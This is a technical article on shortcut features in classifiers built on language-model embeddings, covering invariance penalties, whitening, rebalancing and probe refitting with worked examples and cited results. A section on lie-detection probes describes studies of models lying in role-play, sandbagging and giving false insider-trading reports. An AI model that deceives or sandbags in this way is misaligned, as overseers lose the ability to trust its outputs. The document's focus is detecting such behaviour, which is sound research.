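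In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) report enough figures for a rough estimate on real text. They trained linear classifiers on fixed embeddings from DistilBERT, a small language model, and compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation. In one experiment, they inserted words that agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and none in the final test.

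On Amazon book reviews, where the label was whether readers found the review helpful, a classifier with ordinary training was 81.4% accurate on familiar data and 11.7% accurate on reversed data. With invariant training, it was 75.8% and 67.2% accurate. If accuracy changes linearly between 0% and 80% agreement, the two methods are equally accurate at about 73% agreement. The same calculation gives 72% for news topics and 77% for film genres.

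Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, invariance to the shortcut lowered scores by 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data and raised them by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut's correlation with the label was reversed. A complete reversal is an extreme test, so the gains would be smaller under a milder shift.

The break-even point can fall below 50% if the remedy damages core evidence. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A strong invariance penalty reduced accuracy from 87.0% to 72.6% when the name matched the review's sentiment and raised it from 57.4% to 67.1% when it did not. By the formula, the penalty improves accuracy on such reviews only if the names match in fewer than 40% of them. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from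 75.9% to 71.6%. Perhaps the language model already associates these actors with certain kinds of film, so that suppressing the names also suppressed other evidence about sentiment. A weaker penalty slightly improved overall accuracy.

A designer can also estimate *q* from unlabelled texts. In the two-feature example, the average product of the core feature and the shortcut is 2*q* − 1, and a thousand texts give an estimate of *q* with a standard error of about two percentage points. The method works because the core feature's relation to the label has not changed and its noise is independent of the shortcut.

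*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general method. The method assumes that only the joint frequencies of label and shortcut change at deployment. It alternates between estimating the labels of unlabelled deployed examples and re-estimating those frequencies, then adjusts the classifier's predictions to match. On several image and text datasets and on chest X-rays, it did better than ordinary training and methods that aim for invariance.

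*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) takes a similar approach, using predictions from stable features to learn how to use unstable ones in a new setting. It proves that this produces the best possible classifier for that setting, under certain conditions and with enough unlabelled data. Such methods need access to the shortcut feature, which is a reason to penalise a classifier's weights instead of permanently erasing the feature from the embeddings.

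### Shortcuts that help without adding information

In the two-feature example, the shortcut improves predictions because the core feature is noisy. Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy when the core features determine the label exactly. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where training chooses the smallest weights that fit the examples. Having fewer examples than features is common with embeddings of several thousand numbers.

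Suppose that the label is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the shortcut is *z*₁ + α*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are core features. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so its label is 2 and its shortcut value is 1. Training chooses the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares. Without the shortcut, the core features get weights (2, 0). With it, they get (1, 0) and the shortcut gets a weight of 1, which adds α to the classifier's total weight on *z*₂. The correct weight on *z*₂ is 2, so removing the shortcut increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4.

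Removing the shortcut can affect groups differently. For example, with a third core feature, the label could be 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ + 2*z*₃ and the shortcut *z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃. If the single training example stays the same, with *z*₃ = 0, the effective weights are (2, 2, −2) with the shortcut and (2, 0, 0) without it. Removing the shortcut then hurts a group whose members differ mainly in *z*₂ and helps a group whose members differ mainly in *z*₃. Balancing the data so that the shortcut and label are independent does not determine which classifier is better, because that depends on directions the training examples do not cover.

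Khani and Liang found unequal effects on real text too. They trained a logistic regression on word frequencies from 500 Wikipedia comments, with and without 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". Removing the terms reduced accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest difference in accuracy between identity terms shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on harmless ones. Accuracy changed most on comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on the toxic ones and rising by 19 on the harmless ones. Some of the lost accuracy was agreement with biased labels, since the raters had marked as toxic a comment saying that a user was gay.

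A small loss of average accuracy on familiar data is a weak reason to keep a shortcut. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the label was the left digit, and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. Removing the right digit's label from the input lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs but raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on the rest. At these accuracies, removal improves average accuracy if the share of matching pairs falls below about 86%, four points lower than in the original data.

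Khani and Liang's remedy is self-training, in which the classifier with the shortcut labels a large set of unlabelled examples and a second classifier without the shortcut learns from both those labels and the original ones. This recovered all the lost accuracy on the digits and about half of it on the comments. In their linear model, however, the second classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the first, including its errors on groups that the shortcut harmed. On digit pairs that did not match, self-training reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 56.7%. More labelled data also narrowed the gap and is a safer remedy.

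A ridge penalty can lead a model to use a redundant shortcut even when examples are plentiful. Suppose the label equals the core feature, the core feature and the shortcut both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Least squares gives a weight of 1 to the core feature and 0 to the shortcut. With a ridge penalty of strength 0.1, the weights are 0.81 and 0.14, because splitting the weight between correlated features reduces the sum of squared weights.

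In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that, for normally distributed data and with enough examples, the ridge penalty that minimises loss on familiar data lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases the shortcut's influence. Tuning the penalty on ordinary validation data can therefore make a model rely on a feature that carries no extra information. That reliance becomes harmful when the core feature and the shortcut vary independently.

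### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

For some features, invariance is the wrong goal. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves the review's sentiment unchanged, whereas deleting "not" often reverses the meaning. They describe the difference with two probabilities:

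- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both close to zero for the director's name. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on the words around it. A classifier is wrong if it predicts a negative review whenever "not" appears, or if its score never changes when the word appears.

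Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used INLP to remove features from its embeddings. Removing an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks they had added to the end of some sentences, barely affected accuracy. Removing word overlap between the two sentences, which is relevant to the answer, caused a large drop in accuracy in the group they examined. Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP can accidentally damage core features, but the small effect of removing the exclamation marks suggests that such damage does not explain the whole drop.

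The alignment penalty can do the same damage, depending on how the designer estimates the direction. Suppose *a* is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and *n* is −1 if the sentence contains "not" and 1 otherwise. The sentiment is the product *an*. No weighted sum of *a* and *n* equals this product, so a linear classifier needs an embedding that also includes it, such as (*a*, *n*, *an*). The weights (0, 0, 1) classify "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" correctly.

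Adding "not" moves the embedding of "good" by (0, −2, −2) and that of "bad" by (0, −2, 2). The result of a very strong penalty depends on the edits behind it:

- If the designer edits only sentences with "good", the penalty stops "not" from changing their score. The classifier can get at most three of the four phrases right.
- If the designer edits equal numbers of both, the average change is (0, −2, 0). The weights (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular to it, so the penalty does no harm.
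- If the designer then adds a second direction to capture how the change varies between texts, that direction is (0, 0, 1). The classifier is left with *a* alone and does no better than guessing.

Penalising a larger subspace makes the classifier more fully invariant to a feature, which helps if the feature is irrelevant but does serious damage if it is necessary. For necessary features, it is better to add training examples of the rare combinations, such as "not bad". Balancing the labels within each group does not guarantee equal performance across groups. Joshi and colleagues trained models only on sentence pairs with high word overlap and balanced labels, and the models still did poorly on pairs with low overlap.

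### The dispute over correlations with single words

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the more radical view that, in tasks meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in sarcastic or negated sentences, and a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone. They therefore want data in which each label is equally likely given any single word.

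Human-written data rarely meet this standard. In Gardner and colleagues' model, writers discard a proportion *r* of the examples that pair a word with one of two labels. The other label's share among texts with the word then rises from ½ to 1/(2 − *r*), or two-thirds when *r* is ½. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring the share back to ½.

A designer who applied this definition to the alignment penalty would list nearly every word as an unwanted feature. In data that meet the standard, each word is uncorrelated with the label. By the theorem behind LEACE, a linear classifier that uses only which words are present cannot beat a constant prediction on such data. The standard makes sense for testing whether a model combines words correctly, but not for deciding which evidence a classifier may use. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify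 reviews accurately.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a feature's correlation with the label is separate from its effect on the label. In his example, reviews mention either pizza or sushi, and 90% of the pizza reviews might be positive. Swapping "pizza" for "sushi" would not change a review's sentiment, so the correlation is a shortcut. Conversely, if reviewers use negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, neither "not" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, yet changing either word would reverse the sentiment. He concludes that statistics alone cannot identify a harmful correlation. The designer also needs to know whether the label should change when the feature does.

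Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that removing all such correlations is neither possible nor desirable. If single words must be uninformative because context can change their meaning, the same applies to pairs of words and longer phrases. Balancing every phrase up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. They also argue that when a text leaves something unsaid, readers need default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. Similarly, in the two-feature example, a classifier that ignores the shortcut can only guess when the core feature is close to zero, while the shortcut is right with probability *q*.

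After these replies, only Gardner and colleagues' concern about deployment still holds. A classifier that relies on "amazing" will do badly on a forum full of sarcasm. But that depends on how often the word and the label agree there, and we can use the break-even calculation to judge each case.

### Features that the classifier must not use

If a rule forbids a feature, the break-even point is irrelevant. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, measured what a global insurance company might lose under such a rule. The task was to decide from a written account of a car accident whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. The decision may depend on facts such as running a red light, but not on a driver's gender or nationality.

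Kenny and Shah restricted the classifier to permitted concepts instead of penalising forbidden directions. Their system uses BERT to compare each sentence with eight concepts, such as the insured driver being at fault or the other driver taking no defensive action. It calculates the answer from those eight similarities alone, and an expert decided in advance whether each concept counts for or against each answer. Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.8% on the insurance data and from 84.2% to 77.4% on a public set of beer reviews.

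Much of this loss came from the system's design. A version that also read each sentence separately but learned its own concepts scored 63.3% on the insurance data and 80.1% on the beer reviews, so restricting the concepts to the permitted ones accounts for only about 2.5 points of the loss in each case.

The experiment also does not show that the system followed the rule. The correct concept had the highest similarity in only 45.9% of labelled insurance examples, so the similarities may carry other information. A more direct test would have been to change a driver's gender in the accident reports and check whether the answers changed.

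In a pilot study, eight insurance adjusters each judged eight accidents, half of them with the system's help. They made one mistake in total, so a less accurate classifier doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions when experts check it. They took 110 seconds per case with help and 123 without, a difference too small to be reliable with so few people.

The alignment penalty suits a rule that forbids particular features better than one that permits only a few. Penalising eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional embedding leaves the other 4,088 dimensions unrestricted. The designer also has to establish what the rule forbids. In the two-feature example, banning direct use lowers accuracy by seven points, while requiring equal average scores lowers it by 29.

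### Conditions to check before adding a penalty

1. Does a rule forbid the feature? If so, set the penalty by how much the score still changes on edited pairs, whatever happens to accuracy. If the rule permits only certain features, use a classifier restricted to those.
2. If no rule applies, does the correct label change when an editor changes only this feature? If it often does, leave the feature off the list and collect more examples of its rare combinations.
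3. How often will the feature agree with the label in deployment? If the rate is stable and well above the break-even point, use a weak penalty or none. If it is unknown or likely to vary, use a strong one.
4. Does the penalty reduce accuracy on texts that lack the feature? If so, the direction may contain core evidence, or the training set may be too small. Check the direction against edited texts before increasing λ.
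5. Which groups gain and which lose? A change of one point in average accuracy can hide a change of 40 points for one group.

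## Shortcuts that the list of directions misses

The alignment penalty acts only on the directions that the designer lists. If the embedding also represents the unwanted feature along an unlisted direction, the classifier can keep the penalty low and still use the feature. For example, one direction might respond to the word "Muslim" and another to mosques and Arabic names. Many comments that mention Islam would move the embedding along both.

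### A second copy of the shortcut

Adding a third coordinate to the two-feature example shows how much one missing direction can matter. The new coordinate equals the shortcut plus normally distributed noise with variance 0.25. Despite the noise, its sign matches the shortcut's 98% of the time.

Ordinary training gives the copy no weight, because the original shortcut coordinate already contains everything useful in it. A designer who inspects the trained classifier would therefore find only the original in use and might list only that direction. A very strong penalty on it has the same effect as deleting the coordinate. Training then chooses a core weight *a* and a copy weight *b* that satisfy

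2*a* + 0.8*b* = 1
0.8*a* + 1.25*b* = 0.8

The 1.25 is the average square of the copy, with 1 from the shortcut plus 0.25 from the noise. The solution is *a* = 0.33 and *b* = 0.43. In the worst group, the copy usually points to the wrong label and outweighs the core feature, so accuracy is Φ(−0.26), or 40%.

| Directions penalised | Weights (core, shortcut, copy) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
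|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.265, 0.588, 0) | 11% | 91% |
| Shortcut coordinate only | (0.328, 0, 0.430) | 40% | 92% |
| Difference of means within each label | (0.5, 0, 0) | 84% | 84% |

Average accuracy rises slightly when the designer deletes the first coordinate, so ordinary validation data would not reveal the problem. The penalty term does not reveal it either, because the classifier is exactly perpendicular to the listed direction. But changing the shortcut moves the embedding along both coordinates, so the shortcut's pattern is (0, 1, 1). Flipping the shortcut from −1 to 1 still changes the score by 0.86, while flipping the label changes it by only 0.66 through the core feature.

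The difference of means includes both the shortcut and its copy. Within each label it is (0, 2, 2), and a strong penalty on it forces the weights on the shortcut and its copy to be equal and opposite. Their contributions then cancel except for the copy's noise, which is unrelated to the label, so the best weight on both is zero and worst-group accuracy returns to 84%. Here too, comparing texts within each label or using edited pairs keeps the core feature out of the difference.

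*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes the same problem for methods that train on edited examples, such as images with a new background. Any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts, and suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, which researchers call the Whac-a-Mole effect. In the example above, this happens because the copy is redundant with the original, so it was useless to the classifier until the penalty removed the original.

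### Features split across many latents

This is a particular risk for lists of sparse autoencoder latents, because autoencoders often split one feature among several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may be split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a more awkward case in GPT-2 small, where at least ten latents shared one two-valued feature about position in a sentence. Each activated on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning, and the sets barely overlapped. A language model that judges latents one at a time would be unlikely to flag any of these.

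Absorption, described earlier, can also stop a feature's main latent from activating on some texts that contain the feature. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, several other latents together often cover these texts. If the designer lists only the main latent, the classifier can still use the feature on them.

Flagging every latent solves the problem only if the penalty is strong enough. Suppose ten perpendicular latents each carry a perfect copy of the shortcut, and the classifier's total weight on them is *t*. If the classifier gives each latent a weight of *t*/10, the sum of squares falls from *t*² to *t*²/10. A squared penalty with λ = 9 then restrains the shortcut only as much as λ = 0.9 would with a single copy, and worst-group accuracy is 64% instead of 82%. The absolute-value penalty that Wu and colleagues used avoids this, because ten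 weights of *t*/10 still add up to *t*.

Fel and colleagues' method for chest X-rays is a safer way to use latents, because it takes the penalised directions from differences between full embeddings. If unflagged latents change along with the flagged ones, the differences include their directions too. The method still misses forms of the feature that never occur in the selected examples.

### Refitting a probe after removing a direction

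A designer who knows the unwanted feature can test whether a list of directions covers it. Jiang (2026) used such a test in *Refit the Probe* to criticise a common experiment in interpretability research. Researchers train a probe to read a feature from a model's internal activations, then delete the probe's direction. They conclude that the model needs the feature if its performance falls, and does not need it otherwise. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the feature, so Jiang checked by training a new probe on the remaining activations.

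The test covered five kinds of small sequence model, including a Transformer and the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU, each with four layers and 128 numbers per token. They learned three tasks: tracking whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones, combining permutations, and counting open brackets. Four training runs for each combination of model and task gave 60 cases. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Both probes had an accuracy of 1.000 for the Transformer on the bracket task. For Mamba, a newer alternative to the Transformer, accuracy on the odd-or-even task was 0.987 with the old probe and 0.988 with the new one.

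Jiang then applied INLP until no new probe could beat chance or the run reached a limit of 100 directions. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, some or all of the runs reached the limit first. Jiang also tested two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, with 768 numbers per token. The feature became unreadable in only 4 of 16 runs, even with a limit of 256 directions.

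These counts exaggerate how many directions a designer has to penalise, because INLP removes filters instead of patterns. In Jiang's example, the activations are (*y*, *y*) and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can read *y* perfectly. The difference of means is (2, 2), and deleting its direction leaves (0, 0). By the theorem behind LEACE, one such deletion is enough to hide a two-valued feature, such as odd or even, from every linear probe on the data used to compute the means. Bracket depth had 11 possible values in these experiments, so hiding it takes at most ten deletions.

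One of the probes also pointed in a direction that the model hardly used. Jiang had trained the probes on coordinates rescaled to equal variance, and converting the weights back to the original scale enlarges those on coordinates that barely vary. In Mamba-130M on the odd-or-even task, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 0.02%, while deleting up to 256 successive probe directions reduced it by 89%. Penalising a classifier's alignment with a direction the model hardly uses would achieve almost nothing.

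For a penalised classifier, the check has two steps:

1. Project the listed directions out of a copy of the embeddings and train a new probe to detect the unwanted feature. Use texts in which the feature is unrelated to the label, so that the probe can't infer it from the core feature. If the probe beats chance on held-out texts, the list is incomplete.
2. Measure how much the classifier's own score changes on edited pairs that add or remove the feature.

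In the three-coordinate example, with equal numbers of texts in all four groups, the new probe is 98% accurate after the designer deletes the shortcut coordinate and 50% accurate after the designer deletes the difference of means. The second step is necessary because the probe shows only that a classifier could still use the feature. The edits should also cover the feature's different forms, because replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" would not reveal a classifier that relies on mentions of mosques.

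### Why training favours high-variance features

The refitting check does not help with a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Whitening, a way of rescaling the embeddings before training, can reduce the classifier's reliance on some of these shortcuts without anyone having to identify them. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) argues that whitening works by removing training's bias toward features that account for much of the variation among embeddings.

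A ridge penalty creates the preference because it penalises large weights. If one of two equally predictive features moves the embedding ten times as far as the other, using it to change the score by the same amount incurs a hundredth of the penalty. If the two always agree in the training data, the best classifier gets 99% of its score from the larger one, even if that is the shortcut.

The preference for large features remains even without the ridge penalty. When a linear classifier can fit all the training labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns *w* towards the max-margin classifier. With the embeddings centred at zero, this is the shortest weight vector for which *y*(*w*·*x*) ≥ 1 on every example. A large feature lets the classifier meet these conditions with a shorter vector.

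To find the exact preference, rotate the embeddings onto their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. Let σₖ be the standard deviation along component *k*, and let *u*ₖ be the weight on that component multiplied by σₖ, so that *u*ₖ measures how much the component contributes to the variation in scores. Then

‖*w*‖² = Σ *u*ₖ²/σₖ²

A contribution of a given size therefore adds less to the squared length of the weights when it comes from a component with a large variance. Whitening divides each component by σₖ, so the squared length becomes Σ*u*ₖ² and contributions of equal size add the same amount whichever component they come from. Scaling each original coordinate to the same variance doesn't achieve this, because the coordinates remain correlated.

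### What the whitening theorem guarantees

Holstege and colleagues prove what whitening does in a model with a core feature, a shortcut and more coordinates of pure noise than training examples. The core feature is *y* plus noise with variance *s*². The shortcut is γ(*a* + noise with variance *s*²), where γ sets its size and *a* is 1 or −1. The correlation between *a* and *y* is ρ, which is 0.8 if they agree in 90% of cases.

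**Theorem.** As the numbers of examples and noise coordinates grow in a fixed ratio, the weights of the max-margin classifier trained on whitened data, converted back to the original coordinates, approach

core weight = (1 + *s*² − ρ²) / ((1 + *s*²)² − ρ²)
shortcut weight = ρ*s*² / (γ((1 + *s*²)² − ρ²))

The proof first shows that the max-margin classifier on whitened data gives every training example a score of exactly *y*. With so many coordinates, some weight vector can do this. After whitening, this vector is the shortest one whose average value of *y*(*w*·*x*) is at least 1. Every max-margin candidate has a value of at least 1 on each example, and therefore on average, so none can be shorter. The proof then shows that, as the data grow, the weights on the core feature and the shortcut approach those that least squares would give if these were the only two features.

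The shortcut's size γ appears only as a divisor in the shortcut weight, so a shortcut ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight and has the same influence on the score. With *s* = 0.1 and 90% agreement, that influence is about 2% of the core feature's. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 5, ordinary training relied on the shortcut for most examples and used the noise coordinates to memorise the exceptions. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and was still far better than ordinary training when there were more.

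But the theorem assumes that the core feature and the shortcut are equally noisy. Least squares gives a less noisy feature more influence, whatever its size. In the two-feature example, the core feature has noise with variance 1 and the shortcut has none, so whitening leaves the weights at (0.265, 0.588) and worst-group accuracy at 11%. Even when the noise is equal, whitening cannot single out the core feature under perfect confounding, because least squares gives both features equal influence.

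### Whitening on benchmarks

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on embeddings from networks trained on three standard datasets. On the bird images, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher with whitening than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with scaling each coordinate. Whitening also helped significantly in classifying hair colour in photographs of faces, where gender was again the shortcut.

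The only text dataset was MultiNLI, a natural language inference task in which negation words are the shortcut. Whitening moved the classifier's weight towards low-variance directions but made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require it. The evidence for language-model embeddings is therefore much weaker than for images.

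Whitening can also make a classifier worse if there are about as many examples as coordinates. Some directions then hardly vary in the sample, and dividing by their tiny standard deviations turns them into large features made mostly of noise. For embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, the risk is greatest with roughly 4,000 texts. In their simulation, Holstege and colleagues avoided the sharp drop in performance by using a covariance estimate that corrects the extreme variances.

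Yoo and Skapars (2026) give another reason for caution in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to recognise deception in role-play, then tested them on other kinds of deception. The probes' AUC was 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

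Yoo and Skapars then showed a language model examples from both ends of each of the first 100 principal components and asked it to judge which components were likely to reflect deception in general. Probes restricted to the 19 highest-rated components reached AUCs of 0.881 and 0.662. Probes restricted to the 19 components with the largest variance did much worse on both tests, so variance was a poor guide to whether a component would transfer. Whitening changes the penalty for using each component, but it doesn't distinguish useful low-variance components from useless ones.

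Like Kenny and Shah's system, their method lists what the classifier may use instead of what it may not. This excludes even shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but it also excludes any core evidence that isn't on the list. Selecting components with labelled examples from the test domain gave AUCs of 0.929 and 0.832, so the judge had missed some useful components, especially for sandbagging.

### Retraining on balanced data

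Deep feature reweighting, a method from 2023, keeps a trained network fixed and retrains only its final linear layer on a sample with the same number of examples from every group. In such a sample, neither the shortcut nor any copy of it predicts the label, so in the three-coordinate example retraining gives the weights (0.5, 0, 0) even if nobody knows that there are two copies.

The method needs group labels and enough counterexamples, which are often scarce. The bird dataset's validation set has 1,199 images, but only 13 show waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample contains 52 images. Holstege and colleagues drew ten such samples, trained a classifier on each and averaged the results. Whitening before this retraining improved worst-group accuracy on the birds but made no significant difference on the faces or MultiNLI.

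They explain this by noting that the retrained classifiers on the other two datasets already relied little on high-variance directions. Sample size may also have contributed. Fifty-two examples are far too few to determine a classifier's roughly 2,000 weights, so the preference for short weight vectors has a large effect. The balanced samples for faces and MultiNLI were larger, with about 700 and 3,700 examples.

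Balancing works only for the shortcuts that define the groups. If waterbirds in the balanced sample still tend to appear in sharper photographs, the classifier can learn to use sharpness.

### Lie detectors that track compliance

A designer can also break the link between a shortcut and the label by writing new training examples for that purpose. The clearest recent example is from lie detection, where a probe uses a language model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is true or false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes and an adapted version of one of them. It counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model gives in its default role as a helpful assistant.

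Their main dataset has 8,916 answers from three language models, half of them given in the role of characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the easier version of the test, the true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones follow a character prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt. In the harder version, both follow the same character prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, one probe's AUC fell from 0.901 in the easier version to 0.328 in the harder one, and another's fell from 0.862 to 0.438. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answers as more truthful.

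Three further tests separated truth from features that usually accompany it:

- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, (13), breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, [11], follows it.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but nothing requires it to answer as Nora would.
- **Likelihood.** A game awards points for wrong answers, which makes the model more likely to give one.

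On Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and most scored below 0.2. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked lies above true answers on the main dataset. On persona belief, several probes were almost perfect, others scored between 0.62 and 0.79, and one ranked every pair the wrong way round.

These failures make sense given how researchers trained some of the probes. When the prompt tells a model to be honest in one half of the data and deceptive in the other, the prompt predicts the label. More generally, models learn honesty and instruction-following together, so a probe may not distinguish a lie from a broken instruction.

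To break this link, von Klinski and colleagues added questions whose prompts demand the wrong answer. For example, the model is told always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled as honest and "No" as a lie. The false answer is now both compliant and by far the more likely. The rest of the training data was simple true and false statements, some negated, and the probe was an ordinary logistic regression.

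The final probe had an AUC of 0.976 on the harder version of the character test and 1.000 on all three additional tests. A probe trained on similar data without the new questions scored 0.885 on the character test and 0.105 on compliance. Adding the questions without any new subject matter gave almost the same result as the final probe, so the broken link explains most of the gain. The character test is stronger evidence than the compliance test, because the new questions targeted the compliance shortcut, while the training data contained no characters of the kind tested.

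The probe also did well on two Gemma models, with AUCs of 0.900 and 0.988 on the harder test. But passing known tests is not enough. An earlier probe on Gemma 4 31B scored at least 0.99 on compliance, persona belief and likelihood, but only 0.171 on the harder character test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other misleading features probably remain to be found.

Training the probe on a different layer can sometimes remove a shortcut without new data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, these probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but they gave the opposite answer when the statement contained "not". A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the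 middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the designer needs | Under perfect confounding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment penalty | Directions for the unwanted features, from edited pairs or balanced texts | Works if the directions come from other data | Features and copies outside the listed directions |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels and counterexamples for every group | Needs new data | Shortcuts that remain unbalanced within the groups |
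| New examples that break the link | Knowledge of the shortcut and a way to write such examples | Works if there are enough new examples | Shortcuts that the new examples leave intact |
| Whitening | Embeddings and a good estimate of their covariance | Does not single out the core feature | Shortcuts that are cleaner than the core feature |

The advantage of new examples and edited pairs over lists of latents is that changing the text changes every part of the embedding that depends on the edited feature, so the designer doesn't have to find those parts. If the designer can write thousands of varied examples, it is simplest to add them to the training data. With only a few dozen pairs, it is often better to use them for a penalty. They may be enough to estimate a direction, as in Fel and colleagues' experiment with 64 pairs of bird images, but too few to train a classifier with thousands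 of weights to recognise the core feature.

The forced-answer questions could serve both purposes. For example, answering "Yes" to the question about oxygen is correct whether the instruction is always to say "Yes" or always to say "No", but it complies only with the first instruction. Averaging the difference between the two embeddings over questions whose correct answers are "Yes" and "No" would cancel the effect of the instruction's wording and leave a direction for compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues did not test a penalty on this direction. Comparing such a penalty with their probe would show whether one direction is enough to remove the shortcut or whether compliance is also encoded elsewhere in the embedding.

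## Nonlinear classifiers and embedding models still in training

A linear classifier relies on a feature equally in every text, because its reliance is *w*·*v* whatever the text contains. A nonlinear classifier, such as a small neural network on top of the embedding, can respond strongly to a mention of Islam in one comment and hardly at all in another. To extend the alignment penalty to such classifiers, the designer replaces *w* with the gradient of the score:

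λ × average of (∇*s*(*x*)·*v*)²

Here ∇*s*(*x*) contains the derivatives of the score *s* with respect to each number in the embedding *x*. Its inner product with *v* is the rate at which the score changes as the embedding starts to move from *x* along *v*. The average is over the training texts.

Minimising this penalty requires the derivative of a derivative. Standard software computes it with a second backward pass through the classifier, a technique called double backpropagation.

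A gradient penalty measures only the effect of small changes, so a nonlinear classifier can have no penalty and still use the shortcut. Suppose *v*·*x* is −1 in texts without the feature and 1 in texts with it, and the classifier's score includes a term that equals −1 when *v*·*x* is below −0.5, equals 1 when it is above 0.5, and rises steadily in between. This term is flat at every training text, so the gradient along *v* is zero, yet adding the feature raises the score by 2. A penalty that swaps components between texts and compares the scores would detect this. The problem did not appear on the fixed bird embeddings, where the gradient penalty worked about as well as the others even with a nonlinear classifier.

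*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures what a vision transformer (a common type of image model) relies on by tracing each prediction backwards through the network, layer by layer. It uses this method instead of raw gradients, on the grounds that raw gradients are too unstable as a training signal.

### Correcting one class at a time

Dreyer and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to image classifiers that had already learned a shortcut. They split each network at its last convolutional layer, kept everything up to that layer fixed, and trained the rest for ten more passes through the data with the penalty. For a network with several classes, their penalty on one image is

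(∇(*m*·*f*(*x*))·*v*)²

where *f*(*x*) lists the scores of all the classes and *m* has one number per class. If *m* is 1 for one class and 0 for the others, the penalty applies to that class alone.

To penalise every class, Dreyer and colleagues set each entry of *m* to 1 or −1 at random for every image. The products of different classes' reliances then average to zero, leaving the sum of the squared reliances. If every entry were 1, opposite effects would cancel. For a feature that raised one class's score by 1 and lowered another's by 1, the sum of the scores would not change, so the penalty would be zero. Random signs gave slightly better results than a vector of ones.

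The table shows their results for the VGG-16 network. All the biased test images contain the artefact, and the comparison network had the same extra training without the penalty.

| Task and artefact | Clean images, no penalty | Clean images, penalty | Biased images, no penalty | Biased images, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays, extra brightness | 78.8% | 78.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
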